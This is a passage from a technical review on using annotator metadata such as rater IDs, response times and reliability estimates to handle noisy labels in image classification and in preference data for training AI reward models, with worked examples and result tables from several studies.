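The first quantity is how much the effect of the metadata varies between labels for the same item. If one marker gives ten points more than another for the same essay, ignoring the marker adds a lot of noise to the marks. The second is how much of the metadata's average effect a model cannot fit using the item's features. For example, lenient markers might get the shortest and the longest essays, and a straight line based on length cannot fit that pattern.

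Collier and colleagues average both regressions over the markers each training essay might have had. This removes the noise from which markers each essay happened to get, so the first quantity no longer matters and the difference between the two regressions depends only on the second.

These conditions are not enough in practice, because the analysis assumes that the average metadata for each item is known. Suppose the "metadata" is a copy of the recorded mark. The regression puts all its weight on the copy and none on the essay. Predicting the mark for a new essay then requires the average mark for essays like it, which is what the regression was meant to estimate. The information condition does not rule out this case either, because a copy removes all uncertainty about the label and so has the highest possible mutual information with it.

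### Replacing the metadata with something else

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested such a copy directly. They retrained TRAM, the two-headed network that discards its metadata head after training, with three artificial kinds of metadata in place of the real kind:

- an error flag, which shows whether the recorded label is wrong
- the recorded label itself
- the error flag plus the recorded label, but with the label given only for the wrong examples

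These features require knowing which labels are wrong or copying the answer, so they are useful only as experiments. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | No metadata | Real metadata | Error flag | Recorded label | Label on wrong examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H "worst" | 55.0% | 64.9% | 63.3% | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10N "worst" | 80.6% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 48.9% | 89.3% |
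| CIFAR-100N | 60.4% | 59.7% | 62.4% | 34.9% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet-PI, high noise | 47.7% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 41.0% | 56.5% |

On every dataset, giving TRAM the recorded label as metadata made it less accurate than using no metadata. The recorded label reduced accuracy even more when predictions were averaged over the metadata. That method scored 0.8% on ImageNet-PI and, without early stopping, 10.0% on both ten-class datasets, the same as guessing.

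Distillation was largely unaffected on the three CIFAR datasets. A teacher that copies the recorded label presumably passes that label to the student, which still has to learn from the photographs.

### The shortcut

The damage comes from the way neural networks learn. With the usual loss, the correction from each training example is proportional to the gap between 100% and the probability the network gives the recorded label. If the recorded label is "deer" and the network gives it a probability of 30%, the gap is 70 points and the correction is large, while at 99% the correction is almost zero.

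When TRAM was given the recorded label as metadata, its metadata head quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training examples. The corrections then nearly vanished for both right and wrong labels. The body of the network learns only through that head, so it received little training signal for extracting anything useful from the photographs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this a *learning shortcut*.

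The same shortcut is useful if it works only for wrong labels. When the metadata included the label only for wrong examples, the metadata head fitted those examples quickly, and they stopped influencing the body of the network. The network still had to learn the right labels from the photographs. This version had the highest accuracy on all four datasets.

More surprisingly, a perfect error flag did no better than the real metadata on CIFAR-10H. The flag scored 63.3% and the real metadata 64.9%, a difference small enough to be chance, but without early stopping they scored 46.5% and 59.2%. The researchers suggest that a flag with only two values does not distinguish one mislabelled example from another, so the network still needs the photograph to memorise *which* wrong label each example has. A combination of rater ID, time on task and position in the session is nearly unique to each label,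 so the metadata head can use it to memorise the wrong labels instead.

Averaging did even worse with the flag when trained to the end, scoring 39.3% compared with 42.6% for a network with no metadata. Knowing exactly which labels are wrong can therefore do harm if the training method uses that knowledge badly.

On CIFAR-10N, the flag raised accuracy from 80.6% to 87.9%, so TRAM could have gained a lot from better metadata. The real metadata, which consists of batch averages, did not improve accuracy.

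### How much is there to gain?

When fewer labels are wrong, metadata has less room to help but can do just as much harm. On the "uniform" version of CIFAR-10H, where few labels are wrong, a network with no metadata scored 85.8%. TRAM scored 87.6% when its metadata was the recorded label on wrong examples only, so even nearly ideal metadata could add only 1.8 points. When the metadata leaked the recorded label on every example, TRAM scored 47.3%, which is 38.5 points below the network with no metadata.

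Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say their findings also hold at low noise, but their results include an exception. On the low-noise version of ImageNet-PI, TRAM scored 66.8% with the supposedly near-ideal metadata and 68.3% with none.

The labels used to decide when to stop training also matter. The researchers normally stopped training each network when it did best on held-out noisy labels, most of which are wrong in CIFAR-10H "worst". When they used correct labels for the held-out photographs, TRAM's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.7% with the real metadata and from 67.8% to 77.4% with the near-ideal metadata. The held-out set had only about 400 photographs, so an organisation could afford to have experts check the labels in a set that size.

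Network size also matters. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues enlarged the network's body, accuracy first rose and then fell, because a larger body can memorise wrong labels from the photographs and relies less on the metadata. A larger metadata head had the opposite effect and improved accuracy. A metadata feature that helps in a small trial may therefore stop helping in a bigger model.

Metadata can accidentally reveal the recorded label. If the "deer" button is always on the left of the screen, the click position reveals the label. So does the number of keystrokes if raters type the category, or a rater's ID if each rater handles only one category, such as invoices. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues warn against adding complex metadata without checking whether it reveals the label.

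### Why good predictors added little in dopanim

Several facts about dopanim's 20 raters, such as their scores on wildlife questions, predicted their accuracy well. The researchers who built the dataset tested whether these facts also improve a classifier. They summarised each rater's questionnaire answers, tutorials attended, average time on task and consistency on repeated images as a list of numbers, then added these numbers to two methods that train on individual raters' labels.

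Herde's *Multi-Annotator Deep Learning* describes the first method, MaDL, which represents raters as points in a space and uses the distances between them to account for raters whose labels are correlated. *Annot-Mix*, by Herde, Lührs and colleagues, describes the second, which trains on blends of two examples, such as 70% of Ana's photograph, ID and label with 30% of Ben's. Blending makes it harder for the network to memorise what a particular rater said about a particular photograph.

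The table covers the four versions of dopanim that contain all the labels or a random selection of them. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Labels per photograph | Average labels per rater | MaDL, no metadata | Gain from metadata | Annot-Mix, no metadata | Gain from metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524 | 71.7% | 3.1 | 78.2% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1,048 | 75.5% | 1.3 | 80.0% | 0.1 |
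| 3 on average | 1,564 | 77.4% | 1.6 | 81.3% | 0.0 |
| 5 | 2,602 | 79.6% | 0.2 | 82.2% | 0.0 |

Metadata clearly helped MaDL when each photograph had one label, where the gain had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, but the gain almost disappeared when each photograph had all its labels. Metadata made no clear difference to Annot-Mix. In three further versions that favoured wrong labels, metadata improved MaDL by 1.5 to 3.4 points and changed Annot-Mix by −0.6 to +0.7. Switching from MaDL to Annot-Mix gave a larger gain than adding metadata to MaDL in six of the seven versions, and an equal gain in the other.

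The weak results are less puzzling given that both methods already use the record of who gave each label. All the added facts are constants for each rater. Once the rater's ID is known, they provide no further information:

I(label; metadata | item, rater ID) = 0

It makes little difference whether the list of facts about a rater is added to the rater's ID or replaces it, because 20 raters with 20 different lists are still identifiable. The wildlife score predicts a rater's accuracy, but 2,602 of that rater's labels predict it better. The list can still show which raters are alike before there are enough labels to tell. The researchers think this is why MaDL, which relies on comparing raters, gained more.

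Metadata that varies between one rater's labels does not have this limitation. When the researchers weighted the dopanim raters' votes by their slider settings for each species, a classifier trained on vote shares gained 2.0 points with one random label per photograph and 1.0 point with all the labels. It gained 10.6 points when the single label was chosen to be wrong where possible. But the sliders also record a rater's second choice, so they are partly a better kind of label. Even with the slider weights, the vote-share classifier scored about 79% on the full dataset, below Annot-Mix's 82%.

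### New raters and known raters

Metadata can help with a newcomer, who has no past labels to make it redundant. Among dopanim raters, accuracy has a standard deviation of about 14.6 percentage points. If quiz scores had a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy, knowing a newcomer's score would reduce the uncertainty about their accuracy to 14.6 × √(1 − 0.6²), or 11.7 points. Testing them on about six gold items would give the same reduction.

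The quiz's value is very uncertain, because a correlation of 0.6 among 20 raters is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The quiz would be worth less than one gold item at 0.2 and about 19 gold items at 0.8. An organisation that hires hundreds of raters could estimate the correlation well enough to use it, but one with 20 raters would probably do better to give each newcomer more gold items.

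Even a good quiz quickly becomes less useful as an expert checks more of a rater's labels. After 500 checked labels, the standard error of the rater's estimated accuracy is about two percentage points, and the quiz score adds almost nothing. Rater metadata is most useful where many people each give a few labels, as on crowdsourcing platforms, and least useful with a small permanent staff.

### Gold items that do not resemble the work

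An error model trained on easy gold items can learn that slow answers are more likely to be wrong, because competent raters answer easy items at once and only confused ones hesitate. This rule can be backwards for real work, where a quick answer to a hard item may mean that the rater did not look properly. Suppose the error rates are as follows.

| Items | Answers under 3 seconds | Slower answers |
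|---|---|---|
| Easy gold items | 2% wrong | 6% wrong |
| Hard real items | 40% wrong | 20% wrong |

A model fitted to the gold items would estimate that slow answers are three times as likely to be wrong as fast ones. On the hard items, it would then give more weight to the worse labels than to the better ones, so ignoring response time would be better.

Past error rates can mislead in ways that are harder to notice. If the gold items are mostly easy and Ana and Ben both get 98% of them right, the organisation will treat them as equally reliable, even if Ana gets 30% of the hard items wrong and Ben 10%. Raters may also recognise gold items they have seen several times and take more care with them. The best protection is to draw gold items at random from the real work and have an expert label them. This costs more than collecting obvious examples, and the expert will still get some labels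 wrong.

### Raters who change

When a rater has a long record, recent changes have little effect on the overall error rate. If a rater got 5% of the first 1,000 gold items wrong and 25% of the latest 100, the overall error rate is only 6.8%. Ng and colleagues include fatigue and speeding among their features, which allows for changes in a rater's condition but does not show when they began.

Checking only recent gold items can identify a failing rater, but the rater may add many wrong labels first. Suppose an organisation looks at each rater's last 20 gold items and investigates anyone with three or more errors. It would catch a rater with a 25% error rate about 91% of the time, and wrongly suspect one with a 5% error rate about 8% of the time. If one item in 20 is gold, however, it takes 400 labels to fill the window, and by then the rater with the 25% error rate has added roughly 100 wrong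 labels. The organisation would have to recheck that whole period, which is possible only if the log records when the rater gave each label.

### Raters who learn to beat the timer

Time on task is easy to fake. If an organisation starts rejecting answers given in under 3 seconds, a careless rater can wait 3 seconds and then click without looking. An error model fitted to the old logs would treat these labels as careful ones, and so become less accurate. Honest raters who work fast would have to slow down, and would earn less if the organisation pays by the label.

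A cluster of answers just above the limit may mean that raters are manipulating the timer. Keeping the timer out of pay decisions would give them less reason to do so, and regularly refitting the error model on recent gold items would also help. Past error rates are harder to fake than response times, provided raters cannot recognise the gold items.

### Error rates computed from the labels they correct

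Without gold items, organisations often estimate a rater's error rate by comparing the rater's labels with the majority label. The rater's own vote counts towards that majority, which makes poor raters look better than they are.

Suppose three raters answer each yes-or-no question independently. Two are right 70% of the time and the third guesses. The guesser disagrees with the majority only when both of the others give the opposite answer, which happens 29% of the time. Judged against the majority, the guesser therefore appears 71% accurate and the better raters 79%, so a real gap of 20 points looks like 8. If the organisation used these figures in Bayes' rule, each of the guesser's answers would multiply the odds by 0.71/0.29 = 2.4, when it should not change them.

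Comparing each rater only with the other two removes this unearned credit. The guesser then agrees with the other raters 50% of the time, while each better rater agrees with the others 54% of the time. Detecting such a small gap would take many items, and the comparison still cannot reveal mistakes that raters share.

Training a classifier and a model of the raters together does not remove the circularity either. Suppose the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 90% and the rater is right 90% of the time. The chance that the rater reports "horse" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 10% and the rater is right 10% of the time, the chance is also 82%, so the recorded labels fit both cases equally well.

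Annot-Mix, the method from Herde and colleagues, starts training as if every rater were right with a probability of 90%, which steers it towards solutions in which raters are mostly right. This assumption is sensible for most tasks, but it isn't based on evidence about the raters. Where most raters misunderstand a category, it pushes the model towards the wrong label. Even a small number of gold items gives evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' labels.

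### Estimating the value of metadata before using it

An organisation would ideally know whether a feature will help before building a model around it. The measure that Bokov and colleagues propose, which compares a learner that always has the metadata with one that never does, is meant for this. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that gives guaranteed limits on a model's future error:

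ΔZ = log(average of exp(−λr) with metadata) − log(average of exp(−λr) without)

Each average covers all the models the learner might choose, weighted by how plausible each one was before training. As before, r is training error and λ is the weight on errors.

Suppose two equally plausible models have error rates of 40% and 30% without metadata, and 10% and 30% with it. If λ is 10, the averages are 0.034 without metadata and 0.209 with it, so ΔZ is 1.8 and the metadata looks valuable. Now suppose using the metadata means choosing among 1,000 models, one with an error rate of 10% and the rest with 50%. The average with metadata falls to 0.007 and ΔZ is −1.6. One good model among so many bad ones is weak evidence that the metadata helps, because the learner could easily have found a good fit by luck. In general, ΔZ is positive when the reduction in training error outweighs the extra complexity.

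A copy of the recorded label would do very well on this measure, because a learner that always has the label need never make a training error. Bokov and colleagues have a second test that should catch this problem. A learner passes if ΔZ is larger than λ times the rise in training error when the metadata is taken away. The deployed model then has a better guaranteed limit on its error than one trained without metadata. A learner that had relied on a copied label would fail, because it would have to guess once the copy was removed. Passing does not prove that the model will make fewer errors, because the test compares only the limits on error.

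The evidence for ΔZ is very narrow. In the first experiment, the task was to estimate the shape of two overlapping clusters from eight points, and the extra information was which cluster each point came from. Across different amounts of overlap, ΔZ correlated at 0.91 with the improvement on new data. The second experiment is closer to rater metadata. A classifier learned a circular boundary from 50 points, with wrong labels near the boundary, and the extra information was a rough measure of each point's distance from the boundary. As this measure became noisier, ΔZ and the gain in accuracy both shrank towards zero.

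Both experiments used simulated data and a loss with no upper limit, to which the formal guarantee does not apply. Both models kept all their parameters when the extra information was removed, so neither experiment tested the step at which a copied label causes harm. The information also ranged from useful to useless, but was never misleading. For now, an organisation would learn more from a small trial with its own labels than from these results.

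### Checks before adopting a feature

1. Try to predict the recorded label from the feature alone, without the item. If this works much better than always guessing the most common label, find out why before using the feature, because it may be a shortcut.
2. Add the feature to an error model that already has each rater's ID and past error rate, and test it on later labels from the same raters. Then test a version without IDs on raters it has never seen. A feature may pass only the second test, in which case it is useful only for newcomers.
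3. Shuffle the feature's values among the labels and retrain with the same network and the same amount of tuning. A gain that survives shuffling does not come from the metadata.
4. Have experts label a random sample of real items, and use separate parts of it to decide when to stop training and to measure the final accuracy.
5. Repeat the second check every few months, and whenever the instructions, the pay or the time limits change.

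## Can rater metadata improve the preference data that trains AI assistants?

People who help train AI assistants often compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. These choices are labels, but it is hard to make gold items for them because two careful raters can want different things from an answer. Researchers have tried to learn more from each choice by using how long it took or who made it. Response times help in theory and in simulations, but they did not help in the one test that used real times from people comparing AI answers. Using rater identity has brought mostly small gains in trained assistants, and it is unclear how much of the gain depends on knowing who the raters were.

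### How choices train a reward model

A *reward model* gives each answer a score for how much people like it. In the standard method, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers replace the output layer of a language model with one that gives a single number, r. They then train it on the assumption that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

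Under the Bradley–Terry model, if answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2, a rater should choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible. A further round of training rewards the assistant for high-scoring answers and penalises it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

A choice records which answer the rater preferred, but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the strength of a preference matters. First, an assistant's best choice between a safe, mediocre answer and one that is usually good but sometimes disastrous depends on how much worse the disaster is. Second, strength helps a reward model generalise. If people strongly prefer A to C and only slightly prefer A to B, they probably prefer B to C, even if nobody has compared those two.

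If enough raters compared each pair, the share choosing each answer would show how strong the preference is. But large preference datasets typically show each pair to only one rater, and the share becomes uninformative when one answer is much better. A score difference of 4 predicts that 98.2% of raters will choose the better answer, and a difference of 8 predicts 99.97%, so telling them apart would take hundreds of raters.

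### Why quick choices might be strong ones

The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of decisions in psychology, connects a choice to the time it takes. The rater's evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, the difference in value between the two answers, r(A) − r(B), while random noise pushes it up and down. The rater chooses A when the evidence reaches an upper boundary and B when it reaches a lower one. The closer the answers are in value, the longer this takes on average.

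Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, put the boundaries at +1/2 and −1/2. The chance of choosing A is then σ(v), exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then

mean choice = tanh(v/2)

mean time = tanh(v/2) / (2v)

mean choice / mean time = 2v

The tanh terms cancel, leaving a quantity proportional to the strength of the preference. Time is in the model's own units, not seconds.

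| Difference in value, v | Better answer chosen | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.12 | 8 |

As v rises from 1 to 4, the choices approach their ceiling, while the ratio rises in proportion to v. Above v = 4, the choices barely change, but the times keep falling.

The formula works only when averaging the choices and the times comes before dividing. Dividing each choice by its own time and then averaging gives 3.6 and 11.7 instead of 2 and 8, because a few very short times produce huge ratios. An organisation therefore needs several raters with the same preferences to judge each pair, or a method that doesn't require them.

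Under the theory, a quick answer also indicates a strong preference, so a rater who clicks without reading appears to have an unusually strong one. An error model for labels with known answers can instead treat a very quick answer as a sign of carelessness.

### Tolerating a poor estimate of the time

If each pair has only one rater, a model has to predict the average time for that pair, and any mistake in the prediction distorts the estimated reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that reduces this problem. Let Y be the choice, T the recorded time, t the predicted average time and r the difference in value that the model is learning. They put the boundaries at ±1, so r is simply the mean choice divided by the mean time. The obvious loss and their corrected version are

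obvious: (Y − r·t)²

corrected: (Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

where r₀ is a rough first estimate of r, obtained from the choices alone.

Suppose the true difference is 2, which makes the mean choice 0.96 and the mean time 0.48. The model, however, predicts a time of 0.60, which is 0.12 too high. The obvious loss gives r = 0.96/0.60 = 1.6. If the rough estimate r₀ is 1.8, the corrected loss gives (0.96 + 0.12 × 1.8)/0.60 = 1.96. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in the predicted time and r₀, so it is small if either error is small. Statisticians call a loss with this property *Neyman-orthogonal*.

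For linear reward models, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, because strong preferences make choices predictable. With their corrected loss, the error grows only polynomially. This loss also did best in their experiments, but all the response times were simulated. One experiment used real images from Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of people's preferences between computer-generated pictures, but the researchers replaced the people with an existing scoring model and generated both choices and response times from the drift-diffusion model. The experiment shows that the loss works if raters behave as the theory predicts, but it is uncertain whether real raters do.

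### Raters who want different things

A single reward model assumes that all raters share the same preferences. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer answer A (v = 1) and 30% strongly prefer answer B (v = −4), where v is the value a rater places on A minus the value they place on B. Raters choose A 52% of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices scores A slightly higher. But the average of v is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so raters value B more on average.

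Dividing the mean choice by the mean time does not solve this. In the example, the pooled ratio is 0.17, which still favours A. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a function of time, w(t), that solves the problem. If each choice counts as +w(t) or −w(t), the average over all raters equals the average of v, whatever the mix of preferences. The method needs no rater IDs and works even if each person makes only one choice.

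The function gives quick choices much more weight than slow ones. With boundaries at ±1/2, a choice counts as 8 if it takes 0.05 units of time, 3 if it takes 0.1, and only 0.3 if it takes 0.25. A careless rater who clicks at random in 0.05 units would have about 26 times the influence of a careful one who takes 0.25. Random clicks cancel out on average, but they would add a lot of noise.

The weights depend on the boundary, which can be thought of as how cautious raters are. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the average of exp(−λt) for a large λ, which depends almost entirely on the fastest answers. This estimate assumes all raters have the same boundary. If some are more cautious than others, it settles on the boundary of the least cautious. The researchers suggest estimating a separate boundary for each recorded group, such as each task type or labelling interface. A method that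 needs no rater IDs may therefore still need other metadata.

In simulations, a reward model fitted to choices alone stopped improving as data accumulated, while the response-time method kept getting closer to the true average. The researchers also tested the method on real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They represented the group's preferences as a direction in two dimensions, money and delay, and tried to recover it from up to 5,000 anonymous choices. The estimate from choices alone was off by between six and seven degrees, compared with less than four when response times were included. These results from real people are encouraging, but the task can be described with a few numbers and requires almost no reading.

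### Learning a new person's preferences

Sun and colleagues also deal with differences between people, but try to predict each person's choices instead of the average. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes a few of a new person's past choices and predicts the next one without further training.

A simplified transformer provably cannot always learn a person's preferences from choices alone, however many it receives, but it can if it also receives the response times. This limit comes partly from the simplification, because the transformer has one layer and uses a fixed linear rule to turn its summary of the choices into a prediction. Ordinary logistic regression could learn the same person's preferences from enough varied choices. The proof also assumes that many raters with identical preferences answer each question, so that their average choice can be divided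 by their average response time.

The researchers then tested a larger transformer, GPT-2, on numerical descriptions of the options. The real data came from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would get a random item from the pair they chose. The table shows how often the network predicted the choice correctly. "Unfamiliar people" have preferences that differ from those in the training data.

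| Test | Familiar people, choices only | Familiar people, with times | Unfamiliar people, choices only | Unfamiliar people, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated raters | 92.5% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, 4 examples per person | 60.6% | 63.3% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Food choices, 16 examples per person | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Times helped most with unfamiliar people, as the theory predicts. The gain was much smaller with real people than in the simulation. In the simulation, times slightly reduced accuracy for familiar people.

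### Comparing times only where they are comparable

Kaufmann and colleagues make weaker assumptions. They do not need the drift-diffusion formula to hold, only that a rater's faster choices tend to be stronger than the same rater's slower ones. Their method, ResponseRank, works as follows:

1. Group the comparisons so that times within a group are comparable, for example by rater.
2. Sort each group from fastest to slowest.
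3. Add a dummy entry with a score difference of zero at the end.
4. Train the reward model to make this ranking likely, so that quicker choices get larger score differences and every chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one.

Suppose Ana makes three choices in 4, 7 and 12 seconds, and the reward model gives them score differences of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5. The probability of the ranking is the chance of picking the fastest choice first, then the next from those that remain, and so on, where each entry's chance is proportional to the exponential of its score difference:

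(5.5/10.8) × (2.7/5.4) × (1.6/2.6) = 0.16

If the model swapped the first two differences, the probability would fall to 0.11, so training favours the original order. Because only the order matters, a lunch break cannot produce an extreme value, but it can put a strong preference at the bottom of the list. When a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

In simulations with raters of different speeds, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training. A method that predicted preference strength directly from raw response times, ignoring the differences in speed, did worse than training without response times. Shuffling the times removed much of ResponseRank's advantage, which confirms that the times themselves were useful.

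Kaufmann and colleagues got a different result on real data from MultiPref, in which 227 raters compared answers from language models, with four raters per pair. They trained reward models with different measures of preference strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models. Ranking by real response times performed poorly. Ranking by the raters' own statements that a preference was "clear" or "slight" improved the score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Ranking by how many of the four raters agreed improved it by 3.0 points, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires paying several people to judge the same pair, while response times are a free by-product of rating.

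Even training with random rankings did better on MultiPref's test set than ordinary training of the same length, presumably because the rankings discouraged overfitting. They didn't help on RewardBench 2. Without the random control, a researcher who tested only on MultiPref might have credited response times with an improvement that came from the form of the loss.

### When reading takes longer than deciding

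Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's extra questions hid the connection between time and strength, since raters also had to state how strong their preference was, judge the answers in several categories and justify their choice. Reading is another likely cause. Choosing between two foods takes a glance, but comparing two long answers means reading both, and the recorded time is

recorded time = reading time + decision time

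Suppose reading adds 2 units of time to every choice in the earlier table, almost nine times the average decision time at v = 1. The ratio of mean choice to mean time is then 0.21 at v = 1 and 0.45 at v = 4. It rises by a factor of 2.2 instead of 4, hardly more than the mean choice alone. The total times are now nearly constant, so they add almost no information beyond the choices.

A constant reading time can be subtracted from the response time, and Sawarni and colleagues show that their loss is not very sensitive to small errors in this subtraction. Echenique and colleagues show that with any fixed delay, their original estimate of the boundary grows without limit as the dataset grows, and they give a corrected version that also estimates the delay. Neither method fully handles reading times that vary unpredictably between raters and answers. An excellent answer may take so long to read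 that the rater's preference for it looks weak. Grouping comparisons by length, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, should help, but response times still failed in their study.

Recording reading separately from deciding would be better. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) presents PreferRead, a dataset that pairs each choice with the order in which the rater moved through the prompt and the two answers, and with estimates of which words the rater looked at. Such records might show when a rater finished reading and began to decide, although many people probably decide while they read.

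### Which preference datasets have the metadata?

Echenique and colleagues write that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet log response times. MultiPref does, along with rater IDs and each rater's level of expertise. PreferRead records reading behaviour. PRISM, which Liu and colleagues use as their main example, links the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries to their demographic and cultural backgrounds. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of 3,603 raters in five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons each. For a typical rater, that is enough to estimate a single reliability score, but only roughly.

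HelpSteer2, another widely used dataset, has several labels per pair but no rater IDs. For its successor, the developers collected three to five labels per pair and kept the three that agreed most (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). This removes outlying labels, but also much of the disagreement needed to estimate raters' reliability.

### Giving each rater a reliability

The simplest way to use rater identity is to add one number per rater, β, to the Bradley–Terry model:

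probability that the rater prefers A to B = σ(β · (r(A) − r(B)))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, a rater with β = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.2 only 55% of the time. A rater with β = 0 chooses at random. If the first two raters both choose B, the reliable rater's choice changes the reward model 16 times as much as the unreliable rater's, because the unreliable rater's choice can be explained as noise. Doubling every β and halving every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged, so developers have to fix the scale, for example by setting the average β to 1.

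The same formula can help decide which rater to ask. The statistical information that a choice gives about the difference in value is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. When A is better by 1, the reliable rater's choice gives about 42 times as much information as the unreliable rater's. When A is better by 4, the unreliable rater's choice gives about six times as much as the reliable rater's. The reliable rater would almost certainly choose A, so the model would learn little from that choice about how much better A is.

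A fixed β implies that a rater is equally reliable on poetry and computer code. Liu and colleagues describe one alternative that lets β vary with the type of conversation, and another that calculates it from facts about the rater, such as demographics or background. The second is an error model for preferences, and it could give new raters a provisional β before they make any choices. It could also use a rater's tenure. Other models use such facts to change the rewards themselves, so the same answer can score differently for different people. In these models, a rater's unusual choices reflect taste rather than the noise implied by a low β.

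Data alone may not show whether a rater is unreliable or has unusual tastes. *RE-PO* (2025) presents a method that estimates the reliability of MultiPref's 227 raters while training a language model. Even when the method initially assumed raters were 99% reliable, it gave a minority of them clearly lower scores. But it scores raters by how well their choices match the preferences the model is learning, so someone with consistent but unusual tastes could also get a low score. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which uses a similar estimate for comparisons of emotional content, cautions that the estimate is not an independent measure of accuracy.

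Comparing raters with themselves avoids some of this problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking whether a rater gives the same answer later, with different wording, or with the two options swapped. The results are combined into a reliability score, and the rater's contribution to the loss is multiplied by that score. The score could be the average or the lowest of the results, so a rater who is 90% consistent on two checks and 50% on the third would get 77% or 50%, respectively. Consistency doesn't guarantee good judgment, though, since a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass all three checks.

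### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested whether estimates of rater reliability lead to a better assistant, and not just a better reward model. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), needs several raters per pair:

1. Record each vote as A, B or a tie.
2. Use Dawid and Skene's method to estimate a three-by-three confusion matrix for every rater and the most probable true preference for every pair.
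3. Drop the pairs whose most probable answer is a tie.
4. Give each remaining pair a weight that depends on how far its raters agree, counting reliable raters more.
5. Train the assistant on the weighted pairs.

A rater's reliability is the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix, so someone who guesses scores about 0.33. To calculate the weight, let P be the share of the reliability-weighted vote for A, leaving out ties, and H the entropy of that split in bits. Then

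weight = ½ · (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

where λ is a setting. Suppose raters with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.7 choose A and one with 0.5 chooses B. Then P is 1.4/1.9 = 0.74, H is 0.83 and, with λ = 1, the weight is 0.58. A unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one 0.50. The adjustment is gentle, since the two-to-one pair still counts two-thirds as much as the unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and SimPO and IPO are variants of it. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat those of a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. Before this training, Llama won 30.3% of these comparisons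 and Qwen won 49.1%.

| Dataset and method | Llama | Llama with RGPO | Qwen | Qwen with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

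Counting two further measures, RGPO improved 32 of 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. Most gains were between 0 and 3 points. The largest came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had made both models much worse. Ordinary training cut Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO the win rate was 26.1%, still lower than with no preference training. Qwen's scores in the table were also lower after every kind of training on HelpSteer2 than before it.

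Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing better labels rather than from the weights. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the win rate in the table by 2.8 points. The gain was 1.9 points without the weights and 0.2 without the estimated labels. Using 1 − H directly as the weight, which discounts disputed pairs much more heavily, eliminated the gain. This may be because smaller weights also mean less training overall.

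The estimated labels include many more ties than a simple vote does. On MultiPref the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Some of its gain could therefore come from leaving out disputed pairs, which does not require knowing who the raters are. Huang and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by dropping the pairs that raters said they were least confident about. This raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.5 points, compared with RGPO's 2.8, but produced about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. Dropping the pairs with the most disagreement, without using rater IDs, would be a closer test.

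### What happens without rater IDs

On MultiPref, most raters had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that raters below 0.4 had mostly labelled very few pairs, so their low scores may reflect a lack of data rather than poor work. Shrinking each score towards the average would reduce this problem.

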